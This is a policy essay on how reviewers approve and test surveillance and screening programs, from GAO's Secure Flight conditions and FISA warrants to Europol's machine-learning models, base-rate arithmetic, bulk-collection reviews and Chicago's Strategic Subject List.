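The most detailed public record of program approval concerns the screening of US airline passengers. Since 1998, airlines had used the Computer-Assisted Passenger Prescreening System (CAPPS), which used reservation data to select passengers for extra checks. After the attacks of September 11, the new Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began to build a successor, CAPPS II, which GAO's *Aviation Security* (2004) describes. Passengers would give their name, address, phone number and date of birth. A commercial data company would return a score for how likely the identity was to be genuine. TSA would then search government databases, including intelligence files, and rate the passenger an acceptable, unknown or unacceptable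 risk. Passengers rated an unknown risk would get extra checks, while those rated unacceptable would be refused a boarding pass and reported to the police.

TSA expected CAPPS II to select 1 to 3 per cent of passengers for extra screening, compared with an estimated 15 per cent under CAPPS. But Congress had listed eight issues that TSA had to resolve before it could deploy CAPPS II, and GAO found that by January 2004 TSA had fully addressed only one, the creation of an internal oversight board. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes TSA, abandoned CAPPS II later that year.

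Its replacement, Secure Flight, had the narrower task of checking passengers against the No-Fly list of people who may not board and the Selectee list of people who need extra screening, both parts of the government's terrorist watch list. Airlines had been doing this matching themselves, with inconsistent results. In October 2004 the U.S. Congress prohibited spending on Secure Flight, except for tests, until GAO reported that the program met ten conditions. A later law also required the secretary of homeland security to certify that the program met them, after which GAO had 90 days to give its own assessment.

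GAO's first report, *Aviation Security* (2005), concluded that it was too early to judge. The department certified all ten conditions on 24 September 2008. On 7 January 2009, GAO told congressional staff that TSA had generally not achieved five of them and had not shown that the system was ready to operate. TSA then did more work, and GAO revised its ratings several times. The table gives GAO's ratings when the program began operating and three months later, from *Aviation Security* (2009) and GAO (2010).

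| Condition | Late January 2009 | April 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers can appeal and correct errors | Generally achieved | Generally achieved |
| Databases will not cause many false positives | Generally achieved | Generally achieved |
| TSA has stress-tested the system and shown that it is accurate | Generally achieved | Generally achieved |
| An internal board oversees development | Generally achieved | Generally achieved |
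| Safeguards reduce opportunities for abuse | Conditionally achieved | Generally achieved |
| Security measures keep out hackers | Conditionally achieved | Generally achieved |
| Policies provide for oversight of the system's use | Generally achieved | Generally achieved |
| The system's architecture raises no specific privacy concerns | Conditionally achieved | Generally achieved |
| TSA has accommodated states with unusual air travel needs | Generally achieved | Generally achieved |
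| Cost estimates and program plans are appropriate | Generally not achieved | Conditionally achieved |

"Conditionally achieved" meant that TSA had finished some of the work and had a plan for the rest. GAO rated the last condition generally achieved in April 2010.

### What GAO examined

Secure Flight scores how closely each passenger's details match a watch-list record. TSA decides how much weight to give a name or a birth date, which variations count as a match, and how high a score must be before the system flags the passenger. The system will flag a passenger who scores 90 if the threshold is 85, but clear them if it is 95. The lower threshold produces a false positive if the passenger merely resembles someone on the list, and the higher one produces a false negative if the passenger is that person. Moving the threshold therefore reduces one kind of error but risks more of the other.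 Better information can reduce false positives without risking more false negatives, which is why TSA required airlines to collect dates of birth.

Anyone who approves a watch-list matching system also accepts some balance between missed matches and false matches, and GAO left that balance to TSA. A contractor had built a trial with about 12,000 simulated passenger records, nearly 1,500 of which were supposed to match a simulated watch list. According to GAO, the system missed some of these. TSA officials said this was mainly because TSA accepted a narrower range of birth dates than the contractor did. TSA's intelligence office reviewed the misses, whose number is secret, and decided they posed no unacceptable risk. GAO checked the design of the trial but did not assess whether TSA's definition of a match was appropriate.

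GAO was stricter about stress testing. TSA's own plans called for pushing the system beyond its required capacity to find where it would fail. Program officials had instead done "limit testing," which checked whether the system could handle the heaviest traffic they expected. They argued that they could predict from the results which components would fail under a greater load. GAO rejected this because the tests never exceeded the requirements, as TSA's plans said they should. It also found that TSA had tested only 4 of 14 performance requirements, and each of those separately, although in real use the functions involved would compete for the same computing resources. TSA then ran the missing tests, and GAO changed its rating.

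The review also led to security repairs. In December 2008, TSA had not corrected 6 of 38 serious weaknesses in an early version of the system, and it had not finished testing the version it intended to use. When it tested that version, it found 60 more weaknesses, 28 of which it classed as high-risk. GAO confirmed at the end of March 2009 that TSA had fixed them all. The department had certified both security conditions six months earlier, so if certification had been enough, the program could have started with these weaknesses in place.

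### Did GAO read the conditions too leniently?

In *GAO moves the goalposts to “approve” Secure Flight*, *Papers, Please!*, a civil-liberties website about travel and identity checks, accused GAO of approving Secure Flight by changing what the conditions meant. The wording of the law supports some of the article's four complaints better than others.

The complaint about appeals is strong, because GAO did not assess whether a person on the No-Fly list would get a fair hearing. Congress required "a system of due process" through which passengers could appeal. GAO treated this as a requirement for "redress," which it defined as a process through which people may seek resolution of their concerns. It checked that agencies had agreed on their roles, written down their procedures and begun to develop measures of speed and accuracy. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled in *Latif v. Holder* that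 the same redress program violated the due process rights of Americans on the list, because it gave them no meaningful way to contest their inclusion. The government changed the procedures in 2015, and an appeals court later upheld the new version.

Papers, Please! also objected that GAO counted only one kind of false positive, in which the system confuses a passenger with someone on the watch list. A person can also be on the list by mistake, in which case a perfect match still flags someone harmless. The U.S. Congress had asked about the "underlying error rate" of the databases, which seems to include such mistakes. GAO acknowledged that it had followed TSA's interpretation and had not reviewed how the Terrorist Screening Center, which keeps the list, ensured the quality of its records. GAO had published a report on that subject in 2007 but did not use the findings to decide whether Secure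 Flight met this condition.

The critics have a weaker case about prediction. The law required TSA to show that the system could make "an accurate predictive assessment" of which passengers might be a threat. GAO considered that this requirement did not apply because TSA had not designed Secure Flight to make predictions. Papers, Please! replied that Congress had applied the requirement to Secure Flight by name and that GAO had no authority to set it aside. However, Congress had copied the clause from the previous year's law, reproduced by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), where it applied only to CAPPS II. The 2004 law also prohibited TSA from developing or testing algorithms that assigned risk to passengers who were not on a watch list, so TSA could hardly have shown that the system made such predictions accurately. GAO's reading was sensible, although it would have been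 better for Congress to amend the clause than for GAO to drop it.

The last complaint concerns airlines and travel agencies, which would collect more personal data for Secure Flight and, according to the website, could then use it without restriction. GAO judged the privacy condition by how TSA protected the data it held. The statute referred to the "technological architecture of the system," which arguably included how the data reached TSA.

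GAO generally held TSA to demanding standards for engineering and security, but to much looser ones for passengers' rights. It could use established technical guidance to assess testing and security, but had no comparable standard for a fair appeal.

### How firmly the gate held

Secure Flight started before it had met all the conditions, which is a more serious problem than any single rating. By GAO's account, the law required all ten "before TSA implements or deploys the program on other than a test basis." Yet in late January 2009, with four conditions not generally achieved, GAO concluded that TSA had done enough to begin initial operations, and TSA took over the matching for some of one airline's domestic flights. By the end of March 2010, days before GAO cleared the last condition, the program was checking domestic passengers for 39 US airlines, according to Nextgov's *GAO on board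 with Secure Flight plans*. That last condition concerned costs and schedules, which GAO said did not affect the system's readiness, but the other three, which were only conditionally achieved in January 2009, concerned abuse, hacking and privacy.

GAO's legal power to block the program was also in doubt. When President George W. Bush signed the 2003 law that contained the original eight conditions, he said the executive branch would treat GAO's role as advisory, because an agent of Congress could not constitutionally hold up the execution of a law. Congress could also lift its own restriction. According to Papers, Please!, Congress funded Secure Flight in October 2009 without the earlier conditions on spending, although lawmakers told GAO to continue its review.

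GAO had little control over what TSA did after approval. GAO had accepted that TSA had met the condition on states with unusual travel needs, even though TSA had no data on whether its changes to the CAPPS rules had helped. GAO recommended that TSA ask the airlines, and TSA agreed, but GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented.

The law's exception for tests left another gap, because TSA could use real passengers' data before anyone approved the program. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), the department's own Privacy Office found in late 2006 that TSA had not accurately described how it used personal data while testing Secure Flight. This gap matters even more for machine learning, because developers may need large amounts of real data to train a model.

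### Approval of single searches

To wiretap someone under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the US government gives a FISA court judge a sworn statement of facts. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A judge who refuses must explain why, and the government can appeal.

Refusals are so rare that critics call the court a rubber stamp. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications. Judges and officials reply that this count leaves out most of the court's influence. Its staff read draft applications and raise objections, and the government may then change or withdraw a request before a judge formally rules. In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about 24 per cent of applications over three months had changed substantively after the court's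 questions. In 2016, according to the court, judges denied 9 of 1,752 applications outright, denied 26 in part and modified 339.

These figures make it hard to argue that the judges simply sign what they receive. But they do not show that the approved applications were sound, because a judge can only question the facts that the government provides. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications that judges had granted to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications. The FBI could not produce the file of supporting documents for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported statements. The Justice Department later told the court that only two of the errors in the sample were material and that neither made the surveillance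 invalid. A low refusal rate could therefore reflect careful applications, quiet corrections or undetected mistakes, and someone has to compare a sample of applications with the underlying files to tell which.

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister decides whether a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a current or former senior judge) must approve that decision before the warrant takes effect. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who leads the judicial commissioners, to reconsider. In urgent cases a minister can issue a warrant without prior approval, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and it lapses if the commissioner refuses. Bulk interception warrants need the same two approvals, so the commissioners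 review broad programs as well as surveillance of particular people.

While Parliament debated the law, critics objected that the commissioners would apply the principles of judicial review, which British courts use to check official decisions. They feared that the commissioners would ask only whether the minister had followed a reasonable process. The government answered that courts look closely at proportionality when privacy is at stake, and Parliament added a duty for commissioners to review each decision carefully enough to protect privacy. The arrangement keeps a politician answerable for each warrant, but the minister and the commissioner both still depend on the agency's description of the case.

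The Netherlands adds technical knowledge to the review. Since May 2018 a three-member committee, known by its Dutch initials TIB, has examined ministers' permissions for the intelligence services to hack computers, intercept communications and use other intrusive powers. At least two members must be experienced former judges, and the third has usually been a technical expert. The committee checks whether each permission is lawful, including whether it is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible. If it finds one unlawful, the permission lapses. In its early years the committee rejected a few per cent of requests, far more than the FISA court's historical rate of outright refusals.

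The intelligence services complained that this procedure did not suit hacking operations, because they could not describe every server and technical risk beforehand, and targets often moved to new equipment. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 moved part of the review to another body for operations against hostile states' cyber programs. That body supervises the operations while they run and can stop them. The law also let the government appeal against TIB's decisions. Bert Hubert, the committee's technical member, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the plan. Both sides had a point, because steps that have not been planned cannot be assessed in advance, but reviewing them later may mean that the intrusion has already happened.

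### Europol's plan to train models on seized messages

A machine-learning system creates a similar difficulty, because its builders can keep changing it. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and Europol, the EU's police agency, received a copy of the data. The data contained more than 60 million message exchanges, far too many for analysts to read. Computer Weekly's *Hungry for data* reports that Europol planned to develop seven machine-learning models and run them once over all the data to reduce the number of messages analysts had to check.

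The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, must review certain plans of this kind in advance. Europol must submit a description of the processing, an assessment of the risks to the people concerned, and its safeguards. The EDPS then checks the plan against the regulation that governs Europol. It issues an opinion rather than a licence, but it can use separate powers to ban the processing if Europol ignores its objections.

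Europol first argued that machine learning was not a new type of processing that needed such a review. According to Computer Weekly, the EDPS then began the procedure on its own initiative. The EDPS's *Opinion on a prior consultation requested by Europol* (2022), completed in March 2021, instead treats Europol as the applicant. It records that Europol had asked informally in October 2020 whether it needed a review, and that it submitted its risk assessment in January 2021.

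The EDPS concluded that it could not tell from the submission whether the plan was lawful. Europol had described its aims in general terms but had not explained how data would move through the system, how it would choose models, or how it would make them accurate enough. For one face-matching model, Europol cited 99.8 per cent accuracy on a standard set of photographs without showing whether that figure held for people of different ages and ethnicities. Europol argued that it had reduced the risk of bias by starting with models that other developers had trained on more varied data, but the EDPS pointed out that further training on police data could introduce new bias.

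The EDPS accepted that Europol could use models to analyse data for an investigation, but it was unclear whether this legal authority also allowed Europol to train the models on the same data. A judge who approves wiretaps does not normally face this question, because ordinary interception equipment is not trained on the calls it records.

The EDPS asked Europol to make several changes:

- Check training data for bias and errors, and monitor the models regularly.
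- Show that the training data resembled the data the models would analyse.
- Mark any information that came from a model, so that staff could trace and correct mistakes that had spread to other databases.
- Record who could use the models and what data they had accessed.
- Explain when people would review the results, and whether their corrections would be used to retrain the models.

Europol had stopped the project by February 2021, before the opinion arrived, according to the investigative outlet Solomon. It never used the models in operations. But Europol had begun developing them before the review, so the review was only partly prior. Ten EDPS inspectors who visited in September 2021 found that staff had written almost no documentation on monitoring the training while it was under way. Computer Weekly quotes their finding that all the documents they had received about the models' development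 "were drafted after the development stopped," and that Europol had not considered the risks of bias or poor statistical accuracy.

The review changed how Europol prepared later work. In January 2021 Europol told the EDPS that it did not intend to adopt a specific policy on using operational data to train models, but by June it had one, *Development and Use of Machine Learning Tools* (2021). A new law in 2022 gave Europol explicit authority to develop such tools. The EDPS reviewed further plans, including one for a broader machine-learning system, covered in its *Executive summary of a Prior Consultation Opinion on Europol's 'Machine Learning Toolbox'* (2025).

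In a facial recognition case, the EDPS went further than GAO had on the choice of threshold. Europol wanted to use NeoFace Watch, a commercial product, to identify people in child abuse investigations. The EDPS warned that the software might be less accurate on children's faces and asked for a six-month pilot to find an acceptable accuracy threshold and keep false positives down. Computer Weekly reports that Europol excluded children under 12 and signed a contract with the manufacturer in October 2024. The EDPS later inspected the system to check, among other things, whether Europol had followed the earlier opinion, according to its *Executive summary of the Europol inspection report* (2026).

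### When a retrained model needs fresh approval

Under the rules that applied in 2021, Europol had to consult the EDPS about new computer systems and "any substantial changes" to them, but not about individual investigations. Retraining is hard to place in either category because the software, purpose and staff may stay the same while the model begins to flag different people. The EDPS criticised Europol for not explaining whether, when and how it would retrain its models, and whether retraining would count as a new process. Its opinion did not set a rule for when retraining would require another review.

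The EDPS also asked Europol to readjust or retrain models that showed bias. Requiring a new two-month review for every correction would give Europol a reason to leave a faulty model in use, but requiring none would allow a series of small updates to turn the approved model into something the EDPS had never assessed. The problem was milder at TSA, where officials could change the matching settings after GAO's approval, because a reviewer could read the old and new settings side by side. Comparing two sets of learned parameters would reveal very little about whom each model flags.

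Regulators can approve a range of future changes along with the first version. In the United States, a 2022 law lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for later modifications, and changes within the approved plan do not need a new application. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a change that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification.

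For a policing model, such a plan could allow retraining on newer data from the same source if the new version passes fixed tests for each age and ethnic group. Police would need new approval to use the model for a new purpose, with a new source of data or on a different population, or to change the threshold in a way that shifts the balance of errors. The tests would also have to compare results for individuals, because two versions can each wrongly flag 1 per cent of people and still flag entirely different people. Legislators who want regulators to approve advanced AI models before release will also have to decide which changes need new approval, since developers often update models after releasing them.

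The reviewer also needs to find out about changes that the operator does not report. An operator could keep a dated copy of every version with its training data and test results, and inspectors could compare the version in use with the one the reviewer approved. Inspectors would still need to know that the system exists. In May 2026, after an investigation, three news organisations accused Europol of running a separate database system, the Computer Forensic Network, outside any regulatory control (Agence Europe, *Europol accused of exploiting secret databases in breach of European privacy laws*).

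## Testing whether a program works

Before clearing Secure Flight, GAO checked whether the system could match passengers against a watch list accurately and under a heavy load. Those tests could not show whether such matching prevents attacks. A program can do what its engineers intended and still contribute nothing to its purpose, for example because dangerous people travel under false names or because the police already know everyone it finds.

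Evaluators have seldom tested whether such programs work. At a workshop summarised in the National Research Council's *Field Evaluation in the Intelligence and Counterintelligence Context* (2010), the criminologist Cynthia Lum said that police departments test whether licence-plate readers read plates correctly, but that the first studies of their effect on car theft were still under way. The problem was worse in counterterrorism, where Lum and two colleagues had surveyed more than 20,000 articles on terrorism and found only seven evaluations that met minimal methodological standards. Lum said there were so few because attacks are rare, researchers struggle to get security clearance, and governments prefer to pay for research on the causes of terrorism.

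### The 2008 criteria

The National Research Council's 2008 framework starts with a program's purpose, since nobody can judge success without knowing the aim. The agency should also ask whether cheaper or less intrusive means could reach the same goal. Success alone is not enough. The council gives the example of grounding all aircraft, which would prevent bombings in flight but also keep millions of people from travelling.

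There should then be a scientific reason to expect the program to work, based on the social and behavioural sciences as well as statistics and computing. The program should next be tested in stages: simulations, laboratory tests, small field tests and then larger ones. The council wrote that agencies had wasted hundreds of millions of dollars on systems that skipped stages and then failed. It wanted agencies to test a system on historical data, under realistic conditions and on a large enough scale, and to repeat any successful test in case the result was a coincidence.

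Testing at scale takes large amounts of realistic data, which agencies had trouble obtaining. The council blamed this partly on Congress, which had sometimes condemned systems that agencies were only testing, and partly on officials, who had not been frank about the data their tests required.

The council also asked for red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system as an adversary would. The operators should not know a test is under way, and the testers should be free to do most of what real terrorists might do. A red team for a watch list might try to book flights under slightly altered names.

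The council wrote that "no agency or vendor should do all of the testing" of a program it promotes. If secrecy rules out ordinary peer review, scientists who have security clearance and did not work on the system could examine it, or one agency could test another's system. Agencies should report failures as well as successes, and explain what caused the failures so that later developers do not repeat them.

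The council set no maximum rate of false positives. The acceptable rate depends on the purpose of the search, how badly a flag affects the person, and how likely someone is to investigate further. For example, a program whose flags lead to arrests may need a lower rate than one whose flags lead to a second look at a suitcase.

### Looking for rare targets

Even a very accurate test produces mostly false positives if the people it looks for are rare enough. Precision, the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged, is:

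precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Suppose that a country has 300 million people, of whom 3,000 are terrorists. A test flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. These are the results:

| | Terrorists | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,970 | 2,999,970 | 3,002,940 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 296,997,030 | 296,997,060 |
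| Total | 3,000 | 299,997,000 | 300,000,000 |

The precision is 2,970 ÷ 3,002,940, or about 0.1 per cent, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a terrorist. If investigators spent one hour on each flagged person, the work would occupy about 1,700 of them full-time for a year.

The same calculation works for any population. Let *b* be the base rate, meaning the share of people who are targets. Let *h* be the share of targets that the test flags, and *f* the share of other people that it wrongly flags. Then:

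precision = (*h* × *b*) ÷ (*h* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

In the example *b* is 0.00001, so false positives make up almost all of the denominator. Raising the hit rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change the precision, but halving the false-positive rate would almost double it. For half of the flagged people to be terrorists, the test would have to flag only about one innocent person in 100,000.

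Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2007 that for this reason data mining "is not, and cannot be, a useful tool" against terrorism. He used "data mining" to mean pattern-based searches. He did not object to following links from a known suspect, which investigators had done for hundreds of years.

Harper also doubted that anyone could find a suitable pattern, given how few past attacks there are to learn from. A red team could plan an imaginary attack and record the traces it left, but innocent people leave many of the same traces. After September 11, for example, the police questioned people for photographing bridges and monuments, which terrorists may do but is constant among tourists. Searching for unusual events also fails, because a large country has many of them every day and a careful terrorist will try to look normal.

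Harper accepted pattern-based searches for credit-card fraud, where past examples are plentiful and a mistake does little harm, because a customer whose purchase looks suspicious gets a phone call. The base rate also matters a great deal. If 1 per cent of insurance claims are fraudulent, the test in the example above would have a precision of 50 per cent.

Defenders of pattern-based searches reply that a flag need only lead to another check. Suppose everyone the test flags takes a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's. About 2,940 terrorists and 30,000 other people would remain, and precision would rise to about 9 per cent. After a third such test, precision would be about 91 per cent, and the three tests together would have missed 89 terrorists. Harper said that running a test several times would produce even more false positives. That is true if a single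 flag in any round makes someone a suspect, but there would be fewer false positives if suspects had to be flagged in every round.

This reply depends heavily on the tests being independent. Every model that uses purchase records may flag someone who innocently buys chemicals and a one-way ticket. A later check therefore needs different information, which agencies would have to gather on three million people, nearly all of them innocent.

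Agencies can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller group. If they start with 10,000 people who have some link to a known extremist network, and 100 of them are targets, the original test flags 99 targets and 99 others. David Anderson's *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) describes a similar process at GCHQ, the British agency that intercepts communications. GCHQ taps the cables it considers most likely to carry useful traffic, automatically discards much of that traffic, and then runs searches that combine several criteria to reduce false positives. Analysts never look at the vast majority of what is left.

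Anderson, a barrister who was then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, saw a case in which pattern analysis identified members of an Islamist extremist cell. He concluded that GCHQ would not otherwise have found them and that the operation averted a real threat of mass casualties. This is evidence against Harper's claim that such methods cannot work. But Anderson could not publish how many innocent people had matched the pattern, or how much GCHQ already knew when the search began, so an outsider cannot tell how much the search harmed innocent people or whether it would work again.

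The arithmetic shows that a single search of the whole population cannot justify treating people as suspects, unless the test is far more accurate than the one in the example. Such a search could still serve as a first filter, provided that someone also measures the errors of the later stages. The hit rate is the harder figure to establish, because developers would need to test the model on known terrorists whose records they had not used to build it, and there are very few of these. Even if the model found all of 20 such people, the result would be statistically compatible with a true hit rate of about 86 per cent.

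### What bulk phone records added

The US phone-records program mostly avoided the rare-target problem because its searches were subject-based. From 2006, the FISA court let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then see the number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts of that second group.

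The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) asked what the government had gained by holding everyone's records. Without the program, the FBI could still demand the records of a particular number with a subpoena or a national security letter, which needs no judge's permission. The government claimed three advantages for bulk collection:

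- Analysts could get results almost immediately, while a demand to a phone company might take days or longer.
- The NSA kept records for five years, but regulations required companies to keep them for only 18 months.
- Analysts could see the contacts of a suspect's contacts, which might reveal a link that nobody would otherwise have had a reason to look for.

PCLOB accepted that these were real capabilities and looked for cases in which they had mattered. Its members received classified briefings, watched a demonstration at the NSA, and read secret court opinions and inspector general reports. They could also put follow-up questions to the agencies. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, the intelligence agencies had compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism successes to which their surveillance programs had contributed. Twelve involved the phone records. The board examined each of the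 twelve to establish what the records had changed and whether a narrower request could have produced the same result. It sorted them by the kind of help the records gave, and some cases fell into more than one category:

| How the records helped | Cases, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects | 7 |
| Helped to set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
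| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Led to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

One of the best-known successes was the capture of Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA discovered the plot by intercepting Zazi's emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records provided a previously unknown phone number for a fellow conspirator, but the FBI already knew about him and his connection to Zazi.

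The single unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that Moalin's number was indirectly linked to a number in Somalia that the agency was tracking because of its association with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI reopened an old investigation, and in 2013 Moalin and three others were convicted of sending the group money. They had not planned an attack. PCLOB thought the FBI might well have found Moalin anyway, because the number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020, a federal appeals court that had read the classified record said the record did not support the impression officials had given of the program's importance in this case.

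The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had "made a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation." A majority concluded that the government should end the program because Section 215 did not authorise it and because such small benefits could not justify the intrusion on privacy. They reached this conclusion even though the board had no evidence that officials had deliberately abused the records. The board attributed officials' breaches of the court's rules to the program's complexity and size.

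Some officials compared the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire. The board replied that the program had given no warning of attempted attacks on the New York subway, a Christmas Day flight and Times Square. Officials also argued that the program could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. But the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have asked phone companies for records of calls to it.

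Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, opposed ending the program. Cook thought the majority measured success too narrowly, because investigators also benefit when they can rule out a threat, confirm what they have learned elsewhere, or decide which lead to follow first. The majority acknowledged these benefits but questioned whether they justified collecting the whole country's phone records.

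The program's later history supports the majority. In 2015 Congress replaced it with one in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. James Comey, then director of the FBI, predicted that the new program would work at least as well, according to Anderson. The NSA later shut the new program down after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and its problems with compliance and data quality, according to a further report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The *New York Times* reported in 2020 that the replacement had cost about $100 million over four years and had only twice given the FBI information it did not already have.

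### What Anderson found in Britain

Anderson carried out his review in the summer of 2016, while Parliament was debating the Investigatory Powers Bill. The bill covered four bulk powers, which let the intelligence agencies acquire large amounts of data, mostly about people of no interest to them. The agencies could intercept communications carried by cables, collect records of who had contacted whom, hack equipment on a large scale, and hold datasets of personal information. The government asked Anderson whether there was an operational case for these powers, including whether other methods could achieve the same results. It did not ask him whether the benefits justified the intrusion, which it regarded as a matter for Parliament.

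Anderson had three helpers with security clearance: a former GCHQ technology director, a former intelligence director of the National Crime Agency, and a barrister with experience of challenging secret evidence. They examined about 60 case studies from the agencies, read original intelligence reports, watched analysts at work and questioned about 85 officials. They also asked for internal documents about how useful the powers were, including any that weakened the agencies' case. The agencies handed over many documents, unredacted, and some described failures and unintended consequences.

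Anderson judged a power's usefulness by whether it had made "a significant contribution" to some stage of intelligence work, such as identifying a possible threat, understanding it, or acting on it. He thought it too simple to require that a single power had stopped an attack or led to an arrest, because investigators usually combine several sources. The agencies had to prove their claims, and his team asked in each case whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

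Several cases of bulk interception convincingly met this standard. After a kidnapping in Afghanistan, GCHQ used communications records to find the hostages within 72 hours. The content of intercepted messages then showed that their lives were in immediate danger, and soldiers rescued them. Anderson thought one or more hostages would very likely have died without bulk interception, partly because targeted interception was not feasible there. After attacks in France, GCHQ used bulk interception to sort about 1,600 leads, many more than it could have pursued quickly through requests to foreign phone and internet companies.

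Anderson concluded that the agencies had proved the operational case for three of the powers. He found a distinct but not yet proven case for bulk hacking, which the agencies had never used, and based that finding partly on hypothetical examples.

The British civil-liberties group Liberty (2021) objected that Anderson's review had not tested whether the powers were necessary. It also pointed out that he had to choose people who already had security clearance, because getting it can take six months, much longer than the time available, and that many of these people had current or recent ties to the state. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016), Anderson's announcement of the findings, stresses that he had considered whether alternative methods could have been as effective. That answers part of the objection, because a power is hardly necessary if something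 less intrusive would do. But necessity in human rights law also involves weighing the benefit against the intrusion, which the government had excluded from the review.

The point about the team is fair, but it does not show that their judgements were wrong. Anderson valued his technical adviser's knowledge of GCHQ's secret systems, without which the team could not have challenged the agency's explanations. Liberty, an outsider with only the published summary of one case, argued that targeted surveillance would have been enough. Anderson, who had seen the details, replied that the suspects had used several methods of communication to hide their activities, and that following a known suspect's contacts would not have revealed the email address that mattered.

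### Why the two reviews reached different conclusions

Much of the difference came from the programs. The British power to collect communications records was the closest British equivalent of the US phone-records program, but it could also cover emails, texts and location data. British agencies could use it for purposes other than counterterrorism and run more complex analyses. They also used it far more: MI5, the domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to use such records in 2015, while the NSA searched for about 300 starting numbers in 2012. Anderson therefore accepted PCLOB's finding about the American program but did not think it applied to the British one.

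PCLOB itself judged another American program much more favourably, which shows that it was capable of finding that a large surveillance program worked. In July 2014 it reported that surveillance under Section 702, which resembles part of British bulk interception, had helped to uncover previously unknown plots. Over a quarter of the NSA's reports on international terrorism used information from Section 702 surveillance.

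Their standards differed too. PCLOB gave little weight to cases in which phone records confirmed what the FBI already knew or showed that a foreign plot had no American connection. Anderson counted ruling out a line of inquiry as a benefit. The American program might have scored somewhat better by his standard, particularly in the four urgent investigations. But the Afghan rescue would have passed even PCLOB's stricter test, because Anderson found that the power changed the outcome and that no alternative would have worked in time. The choice of standard matters most in the many cases where a program helps but does not decide the outcome.

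Both reviews also relied largely on cases that the agencies had chosen, which weakens a positive finding more than a negative one. If an agency's twelve best cases show no concrete difference, its other searches are unlikely to look better. Sixty cases, many of them impressive, would show that the powers can work, but not how often they do or how much effort the agency spends on searches that lead nowhere.

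Anderson recognised this problem and wrote that a few success stories were not enough to show overall usefulness. He asked for records of failures, but found that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often bulk interception achieved its goal. Managers told him that analysts kept searching until they succeeded. He suspected that the agencies thought the value of bulk interception was too obvious to need measuring.

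Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used data from bulk interception. That figure measures how heavily GCHQ relied on the power rather than how much it benefited. An agency that builds its work around one source will cite that source often, even if another could have replaced it. The case studies are better evidence because Anderson's team examined alternatives in each one, although the team had to imagine what would have happened without the power.

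### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Evaluators of a police program can sometimes compare people it affected with similar people it did not. In 2013 the Chicago Police Department began piloting its Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people whom an algorithm rated at the highest risk of gun violence. The early model identified people linked to homicide victims through joint arrests. The department gave the names to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action.

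Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood of RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the pilot in *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016). The algorithm had picked people who were already at unusual risk, so the researchers compared them with similar people rather than with the average Chicagoan. They used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each person was to be on the list, based on characteristics such as criminal history, and then compares listed people with unlisted people who had a similar likelihood. They also compared homicides across the city with the number expected from earlier trends.

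Being on the list did not detectably change a person's chance of becoming the victim of a shooting or homicide. The pilot had no detectable effect on the city's homicides either. But people on the list were more likely than the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects after a shooting. Interviews with police leaders indicated that commanders had received little guidance on what to do with the names.

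The result for arrests shows why the choice of outcome matters. If the department had judged the list by how many people on it were later arrested, it might have concluded that the algorithm was good at predicting who would commit shootings, when the list itself may have led officers to those people. The number of people later shot is a better measure because it doesn't depend on whether the police are watching them.

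Matching can only account for characteristics in the records. If the listed people were in more danger for a reason the records did not show, the study could have missed a protective effect. The pilot was also too small to have much effect on homicides in a city of 2.7 million people. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the police used the list poorly than that no such list could help.

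The department replied that RAND had studied an early version of the model, which the department had since replaced. In 2016 it said that most of the people shot in Chicago that year had been on the list. By then, however, the system had scored nearly 400,000 people. A list that long can include most victims and still be wrong about nearly everyone on it, so the claim is little evidence of the list's precision, and it does not show that the police protected anyone.

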